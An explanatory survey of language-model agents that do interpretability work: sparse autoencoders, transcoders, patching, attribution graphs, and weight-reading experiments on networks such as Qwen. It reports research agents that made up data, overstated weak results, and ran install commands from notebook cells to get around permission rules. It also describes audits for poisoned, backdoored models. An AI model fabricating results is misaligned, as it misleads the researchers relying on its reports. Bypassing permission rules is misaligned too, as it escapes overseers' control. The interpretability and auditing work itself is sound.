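# Tool-using agents that investigate features and circuits in language models

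## What the agents examine and the measurements they use

Mechanistic interpretability is AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by identifying the computations inside it. This is slow work when the network is a large language model, which predicts the next piece of a text. A researcher runs the model on some text, looks at the numbers inside it, guesses what a few of them represent, changes them, and observes how the output changes. Since 2023, researchers have been handing parts of this work to language models. In the most ambitious version, a language model acts as an agent that chooses an action, calls a tool to carry it out, reads the result, and repeats these steps until it ends the investigation or runs out of budget. The model that does the agent's reasoning is called the driving model, and the model whose internals it investigates is called the target model.

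### Inside a language model

A transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at each token separately. Each of these parts adds its output to the vector it received (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024, *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*). The vector at any depth is therefore the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all earlier parts, and researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts it into a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable next token.

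Because the parts' contributions are summed, an experimenter can remove or replace one and let the rest of the model run as usual.

Neurons, the individual numbers computed inside MLP layers, make poor units to study because a single neuron often responds to many unrelated things. A likely cause is superposition, in which a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept across many of them (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025, *Circuit Tracing*).

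### Features, sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that researchers train to undo this smearing. It takes a vector $h$ from the model and rewrites it as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. In a common form,

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = W_d z + b_d .$$

$W_e$, $W_d$, $b_e$ and $b_d$ are learned weights, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each entry of the dictionary is a feature. The number $z_i$ is the activation of feature $i$ on this token, and column $d_i$ of $W_d$ is its direction. Training minimises

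$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 ,$$

where the first term punishes a bad reconstruction and the second punishes activity, so that most entries of $z$ end up at zero. The dictionary has far more entries than $h$ has numbers, and the language model itself stays frozen throughout, as *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) sets out. The cost is modest: an early application of the method, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), put it orders of magnitude below the compute for training the original models.

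As a toy example, let $h = (5, 4)$, and let the dictionary have three features with directions $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (0, 1)$ and $d_3 = (0.6, 0.8)$. Suppose the encoder's rows are $(1, -0.75)$, $(-1, 1)$ and $(0, 1.25)$, with biases $-0.5$, $0$ and $0$, and that $b_d$ is zero. The encoder computes $1.5$, $-1$ and $5$, and ReLU sets the $-1$ to zero, so $z = (1.5, 0, 5)$ and two of the three features are active. The decoder returns $1.5\,d_1 + 5\,d_3 = (4.5, 4)$, which differs from $h$ by $(0.5, 0)$. Real dictionaries also have reconstruction error, which is the part of the model's state that no feature describes.

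Training doesn't label features, so to interpret one, researchers usually collect the texts on which it is most active and look for what they share. The result may not match a concept that anyone had in mind. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and found features active on some of them, but none active on all twelve. They also describe general features that miss specific cases because narrower features have taken those cases over, such as a feature for US cities that isn't active for New York or Los Angeles.

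An SAE describes the model's state at one point and gives little help with the step from one state to the next. A typical SAE feature draws on a great many neurons, and anyone who wants to follow it through an MLP layer has to account for all of them. A transcoder gets around this by standing in for the MLP layer. For an MLP input $x$,

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\, x + b_{enc}), \qquad TC(x) = W_{dec}\, z + b_{dec},$$

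and training minimises $\lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - TC(x) \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$. The equations have the same shape as those of an SAE. The difference is the target: an SAE has to reproduce its own input, a transcoder has to reproduce what the MLP layer would have computed from that input.

What this buys is a simple formula for how one feature drives another. Leaving aside the routes that run through attention heads, the contribution of feature $i$ to feature $j$ in a later layer is

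$$z_i \,(d_i \cdot e_j),$$

where $e_j$ is the encoder row of the later feature. If $z_i = 5$, $d_i = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $e_j = (1, -0.5)$, the contribution is $5 \times 0.2 = 1$. The activation depends on the text, but the dot product depends only on trained weights and so holds for every text. Dunefsky and colleagues used the same idea to read a feature of GPT-2 small directly from the weights. The tokens whose starting vectors would excite it most were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests a feature for Polish surnames and their neighbours. Transcoder features also seem about as legible as SAE features. When the researchers examined 50 of each from the model Pythia-410M without knowing which was which, they found a clear pattern in 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features.

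### Steering and ablation

Knowing when a feature activates is not enough to determine its function. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. The neuron might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might increment a count of sentences, and a list of activating texts can't distinguish between the two. To find out, an investigator has to change the activation and observe the downstream effects.

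Steering adds a feature's direction to the model's state while the model generates text:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha d .$$

The experimenter picks the strength $\alpha$. If the text turns to cats, the direction is enough to bring cats about, whatever the feature usually responds to. This matters most for output-centric features, which the tokens they make likely describe better than the texts that activate them. Ablation goes the other way and removes the feature's contribution on a text where it is active:

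$$h \leftarrow h - z d .$$

If the right next token then becomes less likely, the model was relying on the feature for that text. In the toy case, ablating the third feature gives $(5, 4) - 5 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (2, 0)$, which leaves the first feature's share and the $(0.5, 0)$ that the dictionary failed to capture. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) describes a variant of steering that edits $z$, decodes it, and substitutes the reconstruction for the original state. That variant discards the uncaptured part, so some of the change in the model's behaviour may come from the reconstruction and not from the edit.

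Neither operation changes one feature in isolation. Steering the toy state by $2 d_2$ moves it to $(5, 6)$, and running the encoder again gives activations of $(0, 1, 7.5)$. The second feature has turned on, but the first has turned off and the third has risen by half. A dictionary with more directions than the space has dimensions cannot keep them all at right angles, so changing one feature can change others.

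The result of an intervention also depends on its strength. Ameisen and colleagues often had to set features to negative multiples of their original values, because setting them to zero changed the output too little. One group of features had little effect at a factor of −1 but a visible one at −5. They suspect that their interventions catch only part of each mechanism. Trying a single weak setting can therefore miss a real effect, but repeatedly raising the strength pushes the model into states that ordinary text does not produce.

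### Activation patching and the indirect-object task

Ablation also works on a whole component, such as an attention head or an MLP layer, by replacing its output with zeros or with its average over many texts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, note that an activation carries many kinds of information at once, such as the language of the text, its subject and the kind of sentence, and that deleting all of it shows only that some of it mattered. Activation patching instead replaces a component's output on one prompt with its output on another, and the choice of prompts determines which information changes.

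The standard illustration is the indirect-object task. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a competent model continues with "Mary". To do so it has to find the names, notice that one of them occurs twice, and pick the other. Change the second "John" to "Mary" and the right answer becomes "John", with almost everything else in the sentence the same. A patching experiment then runs like this:

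1. Run the model on the original ("clean") prompt and save the output of every component.
2. Run it on the altered ("corrupted") prompt, but overwrite the output of one component, say one attention head, with the saved version.
3. Measure how far the answer has moved back towards "Mary", and repeat for the other components.

A usual measure is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Suppose it is $+3$ on the clean prompt and $-3$ on the corrupted one. If patching a single head raises the corrupted run's value to $0$, patching it has restored half of the gap between the two prompts: $(0 - (-3)) / (3 - (-3)) = 0.5$.

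Copying clean activations into the corrupted run (denoising) tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying corrupted activations into the clean run (noising) tests whether the component is necessary to maintain it. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the two tests can identify different components. If a later component needs input from both A and B, restoring A alone does nothing, so denoising misses it, while noising either one breaks the behaviour. If input from either one is enough, noising A alone leaves the behaviour intact, so noising misses it.

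This second kind of redundancy occurs in the indirect-object task. When experimenters knock out one of the heads that copy the answer to the end of the sentence, a backup head takes over part of its job, so the original head looks less important than it was. The compensation is usually incomplete; one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite found that it made up about 70% of the lost effect.

The choice of prompt pair also limits what an experiment can find. Swapping the giver's name picks out components that track which name is the answer, but not components that respond the same way to both prompts, such as one that detects that a name should come next.

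A circuit is the set of components that carries out a behaviour. Researchers published one for this task in GPT-2 in 2022, so the task is a convenient test for agents. The test is compromised, though, because the model running the agent may remember the published circuit from its training data.

### The logit lens and attention patterns

Two other measurements need less computation and leave the model unchanged. One is the logit lens, which takes the residual stream at an intermediate layer and applies the model's final step to it, skipping the remaining layers. This gives a ranking of next tokens at that depth, and comparing rankings across layers shows roughly where "Mary" overtakes "John". *PatchLens* (2026) presents both the logit lens and patching to non-experts, explaining that the logit lens reads the model's state while patching intervenes on it.

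An attention pattern is a table of weights that shows, for one attention head on one text, how strongly each token draws on each earlier token. In the indirect-object sentence, a head that draws heavily on "Mary" from the last position may supply the answer. The pattern doesn't show what the head copies from "Mary", so agents still need a patching or ablation experiment to test that guess.

### Attribution graphs

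An attribution graph maps how a model produced one next token on one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues build theirs from cross-layer transcoders, whose features read the residual stream at one layer and contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. They replace the MLP layers with these features, hold the attention patterns fixed at their values on the prompt, and add back whatever the features fail to reproduce, so the output exactly matches the real model's on that prompt.

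The nodes of the graph are the active features, the input tokens, the candidate output tokens, and the errors. An edge from source $s$ to target $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

the source's activation times the fixed strength of the connection. Each edge is a direct effect, and an effect that passes through other features appears as a path. Add up all the edges that arrive at a feature and the sum is its value before the activation threshold.

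Error nodes represent the part of an MLP output that the transcoder failed to reproduce. They have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so researchers cannot trace back past them. One prompt requested malware, disguising the request with scrambled spelling and capitals. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace where the model's refusal came from.

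The full graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges, so pruning removes the nodes and edges with little influence on the output. Pruned graphs are given a completeness score, which measures how much of the important nodes' input comes from features and tokens instead of errors. For the prompt "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model completes with "SG", light pruning left 236 nodes with a completeness score of 0.87. The default setting left 55 nodes at 0.70, and a harsher one left 27 at 0.58. Smaller graphs are easier to read but give a worse account of the model. People then sort the remaining features into supernodes, groups that share one description. In a similar acronym prompt, three features were active on the word "Digital", and only the initial D mattered for any of them. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping but found no method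 that covered the cases they needed.

Each graph describes a model's computation on a single prompt. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues call these graphs "execution traces" in a joint review by five research organisations on the interpretability site Neuronpedia. A graph can show how a model computes 57 + 39, but it does not directly show the method for adding any two numbers. In their example, the small model Gemma-2-2B is given the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in". Features for Texas become active, followed by features that promote "Austin". The graph also contains shortcuts that run straight from Dallas to Austin.

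Fixing the attention patterns also limits what the graph can explain. Given a passage that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", a model predicts "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally" token but doesn't show why the model attended to that token, which is the interesting part. The graph also omits features that other features have suppressed, because only active features become nodes.

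For these reasons, a graph is a source of hypotheses, which are tested by changing features in the real model. Over 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the effect on the second of ablating the first. That is good but far from exact, and the substitute model matches the real one less and less well over the layers after an intervention. The researchers also caution that, with attention held fixed, an experiment on two directly connected features is almost certain to confirm the edge between them, so a person or agent can test the graph only by measuring effects further downstream.

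Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* describes tools that generate graphs of this kind for small public models such as Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. The tools also let users change feature values and observe the effect on the output. A program can call them as easily as a person can.

### From one-pass explanations to agents

Automation began with labelling. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), the source of the full-stop example, showed GPT-4 a set of texts with a neuron's activation beside each token and asked it to describe briefly what the neuron responds to. A language model then predicted the activations from the description alone, and the description was scored by how closely the predictions matched the real values. This is a one-pass explanation, in which the explainer works from fixed evidence and runs no experiments.

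The method covered all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2. OpenAI reported that the vast majority of the explanations scored poorly, and that a little over 1,000 neurons had explanations scoring at least 0.8. Scores rose when GPT-4 proposed possible counterexamples and revised its explanation based on the neuron's activations on them, which is a small step towards an agent. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the same explanations against the neurons' behaviour and by intervention, and found high error rates and little or no causal effect even for the most confident ones.

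One-pass explanation has become cheap. The research group EleutherAI estimated the cost of explaining 1.5 million GPT-2 SAE features with Llama 3.1 at $1,300, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. Its detection and fuzzing scores measure how well a judge model can use an explanation to recognise text that activates the feature.

*FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first agent that wrote its own test inputs, along with a benchmark of more than 2,000 functions whose true descriptions the researchers know. These include numerical formulas, string operations, and simulated neurons that return a high value for words related to a concept. The agent sees only the functions' outputs. In one run, GPT-4 tried a handful of everyday words on a simulated neuron and found that "car" scored 0.98 and "cat" almost nothing. It then tried "bus" (0.98), "train" (0.13)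 and "boat" (close to zero), and concluded that the neuron was selective for ground transport vehicles. The true concept was road transport, so the answer was close but a little broad, given the low score for "train".

GPT-4, the best of the four models used to drive the agent in the study, still failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. Its main weakness was that it tended to start with common words like "apple" or "dog", which reveal nothing about a neuron that responds to, say, arachnids. On the simulated concept neurons, it scored 0.56 when it had to find its own inputs and 0.89 when it only described a list of examples that included two relevant ones. Letting it experiment after seeing those examples did not improve its score on this task. On functions that encode facts (a country's capital, a gemstone's colour), however, examples and experiments together scored 0.92, against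 0.78 for experiments alone and 0.74 for examples alone. Llama-2, a weaker model, often made up a function's output without running it.

These functions were stand-ins, and the agent had no access to anything inside a network. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) introduced MAIA, which could examine neurons in real image-recognition networks. Its driving model, GPT-4V, wrote Python programs that called tools to retrieve the 15 images that most excited a neuron, generate new images from a text prompt, edit an image (adding antelope horns to a horse, for instance), and measure the neuron's response. The researchers tested descriptions of 100 neurons from each of three networks by generating new images that should or should not excite the neuron if the description was correct. MAIA's descriptions beat those of an older one-pass method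 on all three networks and often matched those of human experts who had the same tools.

MAIA's developers expected confirmation bias, so they let the agent ask a second copy of GPT-4V, which knew nothing about the earlier experiments, to describe the images. They still concluded that MAIA needed human steering, because it tended to favor its first hypothesis and drew conclusions from too few samples.

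Most agents that investigate the internals of language models appeared in late 2025 and 2026, and the published ones perform four tasks. Some are given a single feature and must explain what it responds to or how it affects the output. They do this by steering and by writing probe texts, which are texts composed to see whether the feature reacts. Others start from a concept and search a dictionary for the feature that represents it. A third group reads attribution graphs to answer a question about how a model reached an output. The rest are given a known circuit and work out what each component contributes, mainly by patching and ablation.

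## Choosing between fixed tools, generated code and raw weights

Agents for all four tasks run much the same loop, but their builders make different choices before it starts. They decide how long the agent may run, what it must record, and, most importantly, whether it can use a few prepared functions, run any Python code it writes, or access the target model's weights.

### The loop

Suppose an agent is studying OpenAI's neuron that activates on full stops and has to find out whether the neuron counts sentences or helps the model produce a capital letter next.

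1. Gather evidence. The agent retrieves the texts on which the neuron is most active and finds a full stop in each.
2. State rival hypotheses. It writes down both explanations and what each one predicts.
3. Choose a test on which the rivals disagree. More texts with full stops would fit both. Raising the neuron's activation in the middle of a sentence is better: if the neuron prepares a capital, capitalised words should become more probable at once, and if it counts sentences they shouldn't.
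4. Read the result. Say that capitalised words do become more probable.
5. Revise. Counting now looks unlikely, but the neuron might promote only typical sentence openers such as "The" and "However". The agent checks whether the names of people rise too.
6. Stop, either because no surviving rival makes a different prediction that the tools could test, or because the budget has run out.

The third step depends on the second because an agent with a single hypothesis has no alternative to test it against and tends to collect texts that fit it. MAIA, an agent that studies image networks, had a similar weakness.

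### What to settle before the run

The budget needs a unit (money, turns, tokens, or runs of the target model) and a rule for what happens when it runs out. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 study the weights of other networks. In some experiments it worked through a Python session, where only expensive operations, such as running a target network, were metered. Calls that crashed weren't counted, so typing errors didn't use up the budget. When a run reached its cap on turns or money, the controlling program switched off the tools and asked for a final answer. The ten experiments cost $83.38 in total.

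Limits on output or turns distort results if nobody counts the runs that hit them. In one task from *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026), a three-day study at the Alan Turing Institute, Opus 5.5 used up its whole output allowance on reasoning in 5 of 9 runs and never wrote an answer. In another, the smaller model Qwen3.8-27B was asked which of two language models the researchers had tampered with. It answered correctly in 8 of 21 runs, and 11 runs ended at a 300-turn limit without a verdict.

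A stopping rule is harder to write than a budget. The interpretability company Goodfire, in *You and Your Research Agent*, notes that a coding agent can stop when its program passes the tests, while a research agent has to judge when to accept a null result and when to try something else. Builders can write down part of that judgement beforehand. *From Input to Output* (2026), which presents an agent for explaining SAE features, uses Anthropic's general coding agent Claude Code as a baseline, with instructions that specify a nine-step pipeline, quality gates, and a protocol for repeating and logging rounds. Kundu also fixed the grading in advance, using a file that specified, before the first call of each experiment, which answers would count as correct, how many attempts there would be, and what threshold would decide the outcome.

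A long run can also exceed the driving model's context window, the amount of text it can read at once. The agent then has access to its early findings only through notes, and some feature-explaining agents have tools for taking them. Goodfire calls long-term memory a crucial limitation. A file of standing instructions helps, but much of what a researcher knows about a project comes from chat threads and from remembering ideas that didn't work.

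Several agents can investigate the same question at once. Goodfire favors this for open-ended work because the agents usually try different approaches, a single useful insight justifies the whole effort, and agreement between them counts as replication. But that agreement deserves some suspicion, because runs with the same driving model share its biases and can agree on a wrong answer. When Kundu asked Opus 5.5 what three small language models had learned to write, it answered "English" in all 15 runs, although one had learned Python code and another Japanese in Roman letters. A second agent may be more useful as a critic, particularly if a different model drives it. In Goodfire's example, GPT-5 caught an error in experiment code that Claude Sonnet 4 had written.

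The log should contain every prompt, tool call, piece of code and output, including those from failed runs. Kundu needed such a log after discovering that the sandbox, the sealed environment where the agent's code ran, had left a folder of downloaded models readable, including the original version of a model under study. An audit of the earlier transcripts showed that the agent's code had not accessed the file system. Even a full log may lack the reasoning of the model driving the agent. Anthropic's interface returned only a summary of it, so the transcript is better evidence of what the agent did than of why.

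### Fixed tools

The three kinds of access trade off roughly as follows.

| Access | What the agent can do | What it costs | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tools | Call functions the builder wrote, such as "steer this feature" | A few lines of text per experiment | No tool makes the measurement the question needs |
| Code or a notebook | Write and run any experiment on the target model | Long outputs, debugging, a sandbox | A bug looks like a finding |
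| Raw weights | Read the trained numbers and sometimes edit them | About 2.6 to 4.6 tokens per weight | The answer comes from prior expectations |

A fixed tool has a name, a few arguments and a predictable output. For example, it might take a feature's number and return the 20 texts on which that feature is most active. The transcript is then a series of tool calls and results that a person can check quickly. The agent also can't introduce bugs into the measurement, because it doesn't write the measuring code.

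A fixed tool includes choices made by its builder. The Python package *circuit-tracer*, available on PyPI, generates attribution graphs from a prompt. By default it keeps at most 7,500 features, then prunes to the nodes that together account for 80% of the influence and the edges that account for 98%. An agent whose tool accepts only a prompt can't change these settings to suit its question. Harsher pruning leaves a less complete account of the model, so the fixed settings restrict what the agent can see. Similarly, an agent that can steer features but not patch attention heads will end up explaining everything in terms of features.

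Many builders therefore combine these approaches. MAIA wrote its own programs that called prepared tools. Kundu's agent could do any arithmetic on its copy of the weights, but the functions that ran the target network sent a request to a separate process, which checked the budget and returned a summary. Finding out whether purpose-built tools beat a general coding agent requires comparing them on the same task, and the sections on features and circuits cover such comparisons.

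### Code and live notebooks

An agent that can write code can build whatever measurement it needs. Goodfire's agent, Scribe, works in a Jupyter notebook, where code runs in short cells and text, plots and errors appear beneath each one. Scribe submits a cell as a tool call and gets back its output, including images.

The session stays alive between cells, so an agent with a notebook can correct one cell and rerun it without reloading the model. An agent that works through separate scripts has to load the model again after every trivial mistake, which is slow when the model is large. Goodfire also found that agents were reluctant to edit existing files and left near-duplicates with names like run_analysis_new.py and run_analysis_fixed_parallel.py. A notebook keeps code, results and commentary in one place, and Scribe gives each notebook a timestamp and a descriptive name.

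Goodfire describes four results, only one of which concerns a text model. Researchers gave Scribe example code for loading Evo 2 (a model of DNA sequences) and an SAE, along with the genome of the bacterium *E. coli*, and asked it to find interesting features related to known biological concepts. One of those it returned, feature 2812, is active on regions that contain ribosomal RNA. Researchers from Goodfire and the Arc Institute had already reported that feature in the Evo 2 preprint. In a vision transformer, which processes images, Scribe identified an eigenvector (a direction that a matrix stretches or shrinks without turning) that could guide which weights to prune to reduce unwanted memorisation. With the image generator Flux, it took the difference between the activations for smiling and frowning faces and added it to new images. In GPT-2, the text model, Scribe looked for the neurons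 that let the model recite the digits of pi.

The Evo 2 case is the most persuasive of the four because its result could be checked against a known answer. But all four are selected examples, and Goodfire doesn't report how many attempts it took to get them or which model ran the agent in each, so the success rate is unknown.

An agent that writes its own code can go wrong in many more ways. Goodfire saw agents that couldn't obtain a dataset make up data and plot the trend they expected. Agents also described an F1 score of 0.5 out of 1 as "meaningful signal", or built a write-up around the one input in a hundred that worked. Some treated 100% accuracy as a breakthrough when they should have checked for a bug. Goodfire's remedy is a critic agent that reviews the finished experiment, or one that watches the session and interrupts when it spots a shortcut. The company expects many of these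 faults to become less common as models improve, and the models it names are now more than a year old.

Agents can also use a notebook to get around security settings. When permission rules stopped them from installing software through the command line, some found that they could run the same command from a notebook cell.

### Raw weights

An agent that reads the weights directly needs no dictionary, has no reconstruction error, and doesn't have to choose prompts, but the weights take up many tokens. Kundu printed a network of 13,586 weights to three decimals and counted 62,900 tokens, or 35,800 with the weights written as integers. Even with integers, a small language model with 0.8 billion weights would take about two billion tokens. Pasting all the weights into a prompt works for toy networks, but for larger ones the agent has to sample the weights or use code instead.

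On 2 November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) at MIT's computer science laboratory reported in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could read, repair and write neural networks at the level of their weights. They ran eight experiments. In some, Astra saw only printed numbers. In others it had a Python session, and in a few it also had a budget of forward passes, meaning runs of the target network on a batch of inputs. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, reports that Matthew Honnibal, who wrote the language-processing library spaCy, called the work misleading for grouping these experiments together. The results do look different when they are separated by the kind of access Astra had.

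The most direct test of reading raw weights used four small networks that had learned to play video games on a 10×10 grid. Astra received each network's 17,253 weights, with no tools, and correctly named all four games. Goworek and colleagues repeated the test three times per network with both Astra and Opus 5.5, and each model was right in all 12 runs. When the researchers shuffled the weights within each matrix, both models' accuracy fell to chance, so the models were getting the answers from the weights.

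Much of the information is in the first layer. The inputs come in labelled channels (agent, moving objects, reward targets, obstacles), so each first-layer weight corresponds to a known kind of object in a known square. In *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, Goedecke (2026) used three lines of Python to draw a heatmap of these weights, in which the paddle's row in Breakout and the maze in Pac-Man are easy to see.

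Goworek and colleagues then trained networks on three games outside the original set. On Whac-A-Mole, Astra found the nine holes and named the game every time, but it concluded that the player collects a mole by stepping on it, when the player actually has to choose the "do nothing" action to hit it. An earlier network had learned to use only six of the holes, and Astra found exactly those six but called the game a treasure hunt. In another game, an asteroid falls towards a spaceship and dodges its bullets. Astra described the layout almost exactly but never noticed that the ship was firing, and called the game Frogger. Astra missed what each action does, which would matter most to someone auditing a model.

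Networks that a language model has written are much easier to read than trained ones. Astra wrote a Breakout network that uses only 815 of its 20,486 weights, whereas training sets nearly every weight to some small nonzero value. Two agents, driven by Astra and Opus 5.5, each translated the network back into Python without being allowed to run it. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states that Goworek and colleagues checked. Written networks could be an easy source of practice material for interpretability agents, since someone knows the right answer, but high scores on them would be weak evidence of how well the agents interpret trained models.

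With language models, finding structure in the weights went better than guessing the training data. In the runs where Opus 5.5 always answered "English", it also had to find the attention heads that copy earlier text, and its answer included the right head all 15 times. Astra had identified exactly the right heads in the original study by multiplying weight matrices together, a technique human researchers had published. This fits the view of Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford, who says in Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains* that the ability probably emerged only because the model had trained on earlier human-led experiments. Where the weights offer no familiar structure, models fall back on prior expectations. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026), Opus 5.5 read the weights of small image classifiers without tools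 and mistook a network that classified fast food for one trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of animal and vehicle photos.

Goworek and colleagues also tried an audit. They trained two language models of 190 million weights and poisoned one so that a certain keyword makes it write gibberish. Astra could open the weights as text files but could not run code on them. It identified the poisoned model in all 10 runs when the poisoning lasted throughout training. When the poisoning came in a short extra round at the end, it succeeded in 7 of 10 runs, and random guessing would do at least as well about one time in six. In the first case, Astra noticed that a few rarely used tokens had trained starting vectors in one model and untouched ones in the other, and it took these tokens for the trigger. They were probably traces of the gibberish, which draws on the whole vocabulary, and no run found the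 real keyword. Astra did worse with adapters, small sets of extra weights that modify a model. It picked out adapters that made a model lie or run a scam in 23 of 32 trials, but it was at chance when the harmful adapter contained a hidden trigger.

### What the Qwen repair shows

For the best-known result of the MIT study, Astra had much more than weights to work with. Takehi and colleagues gave it a Python session and 50 forward passes, and asked it to make Qwen3.5-0.8B better at mathematics without training the model. Qwen3.5-0.8B is a small model that often gets stuck repeating the same lines while it reasons. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, 93% of its answers reached the limit of 32,768 tokens. Astra changed 0.016% of the weights, and accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

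From the published logs, Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, reconstructed how Astra did it. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each pair containing a productive piece of reasoning and a looping version of it. It ran all eight through Qwen, averaged the residual stream over each kind, and subtracted one average from the other. The result, scaled to length 1, was a direction $u$ in which the model's state shifts when it loops. Astra then edited the matrices that write the MLP outputs of layers 15 and 19. Each column $w_j$ of such a matrix is a vector that the layer adds to the residual stream in some amount, and the edit was

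$$w_j \leftarrow w_j - \alpha\,(u \cdot w_j)\,u .$$

If $u = (1, 0)$ and $w_j = (2, 3)$, then $\alpha = 1$ gives $(0, 3)$, which removes the push towards looping, and $\alpha = 6$ gives $(-10, 3)$, which pushes strongly in the opposite direction. This edit resembles ablation and steering, but it changes the weights permanently, and the strength of its effect varies from token to token. Editing every column raised accuracy on practice problems from about 9% to 33% at $\alpha = 1$ and 48% at $\alpha = 3$. The final version applied $\alpha = 6$ to only 64 columns in each layer and reached 55%.

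As a control, Astra also made the same kind of edit along a random direction. This gave 12.5%, so the gain depended on $u$ and did not come from disturbing the weights in general. However, Astra derived $u$ from activations on texts it had written for the purpose. The repair is therefore good evidence that an agent with code can carry out a standard interpretability experiment from start to finish, but weak evidence that it can understand a language model by reading its weights.

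Barry's measurements confirm the number, at 50.9% for the edited model and 7.0% for the original. The improvement was in the model's ability to finish an answer. The share of answers hitting the token limit fell to 33%, and scores on an instruction-following test also rose. On Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops, Astra's best edit raised the score only from 6.8% to 7.7%, so the edit to Qwen uncovered an ability the model already had. It is less clear how reliably Astra would find such a repair. *Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026) reports one run for each budget, and the run with 25 forward passes reached only 14.1%.

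Success also doesn't establish that Astra found the cause of the loops. Kundu gave Opus 5.5 the same task, and it reached between 51.4% and 58.1% by a different route, with edits that all acted at the output. It rescaled the final layer so that the model chose its words more randomly, and changed the logits of "Wait" and of the marker that ends the model's reasoning. The rescaling alone brought accuracy to about 21%. Barry matched Astra's score with a linear program, a standard optimisation method, that changed an eighth as many weights. A version that also worked out the direction without any language model reached 47.8%.

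*A Bias in Disguise* (2026) describes another repair, which gradient descent found in layers 0 to 2. It adds a nearly constant vector and barely changes how closely the residual stream aligns with the looping direction $u$. On looping text, their cosine similarity at layer 15 was 0.206 with the edit and 0.214 without it, while Astra's edit lowered it to 0.065. Looping can therefore stop with little change in this alignment. Editing Astra's direction can interrupt the looping, but the rise in accuracy can't show that the looping starts there.

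## Explaining what a given feature responds to

In the Qwen repair, Astra computed a direction itself and knew from the start what that direction was supposed to represent. With an SAE, the agent instead receives a feature's number and has to find out what the feature responds to. A good explanation covers the texts that activate the feature, leaves out similar texts that don't, and mentions any clear effect on the model's output.

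### Detection and fuzzing scores

Builders need a way to grade those answers. OpenAI's original method had a language model predict the activation on every token, which takes a lot of compute. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) used a simpler standard, that an explanation should let a reader tell texts that activate the feature from texts that don't. Their Delphi pipeline, from EleutherAI, writes explanations in one pass and has a judge model grade them, mainly by detection and fuzzing.

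In detection, the judge reads the explanation and a mixed set of texts and picks out the texts that activate the feature. EleutherAI uses the example of a feature that activates on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". A miniature detection test of two faulty explanations could look like this:

| Text | Feature active? | Judge's answer, given "the word 'stop'" | Judge's answer, given "'stop' after 'don't'" |
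|---|---|---|---|
| Please don't stop the music. | yes | yes | yes |
| I don't stop for lunch. | yes | yes | yes |
| The rain won't stop. | yes | yes | no |
| The bus stop is closed. | no | yes | no |
| She runs a bakery in Leeds. | no | no | no |
| Interest rates rose in March. | no | no | no |

Each explanation is right about five of the six texts. "The word 'stop'" is too broad because it includes the text that mentions a bus stop, while "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow because it excludes the one about the rain. An explanation that named both contractions would be right about all six.

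Only the bus stop sentence counts against the broad explanation, "the word 'stop'". If a random sentence without "stop" replaced it, the broad explanation would score six out of six, the same as the correct one. Few random sentences contain "stop", and EleutherAI acknowledges that randomly drawn counterexamples are weak evidence about whether an explanation is too broad.

Fuzzing tests whether an explanation identifies the right tokens. Every text in the test activates the feature somewhere, and the scoring program highlights either the tokens that activate it or other tokens. The judge then decides whether the highlights are in the right place. In "Please don't stop the music", the judge should accept a highlight on "stop" and reject one on "music". The explanation "the word 'stop'" passes this test easily because it names the right token. An explanation that gets the token right but the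 context wrong can do well on fuzzing and badly on detection, which is a reason to run both.

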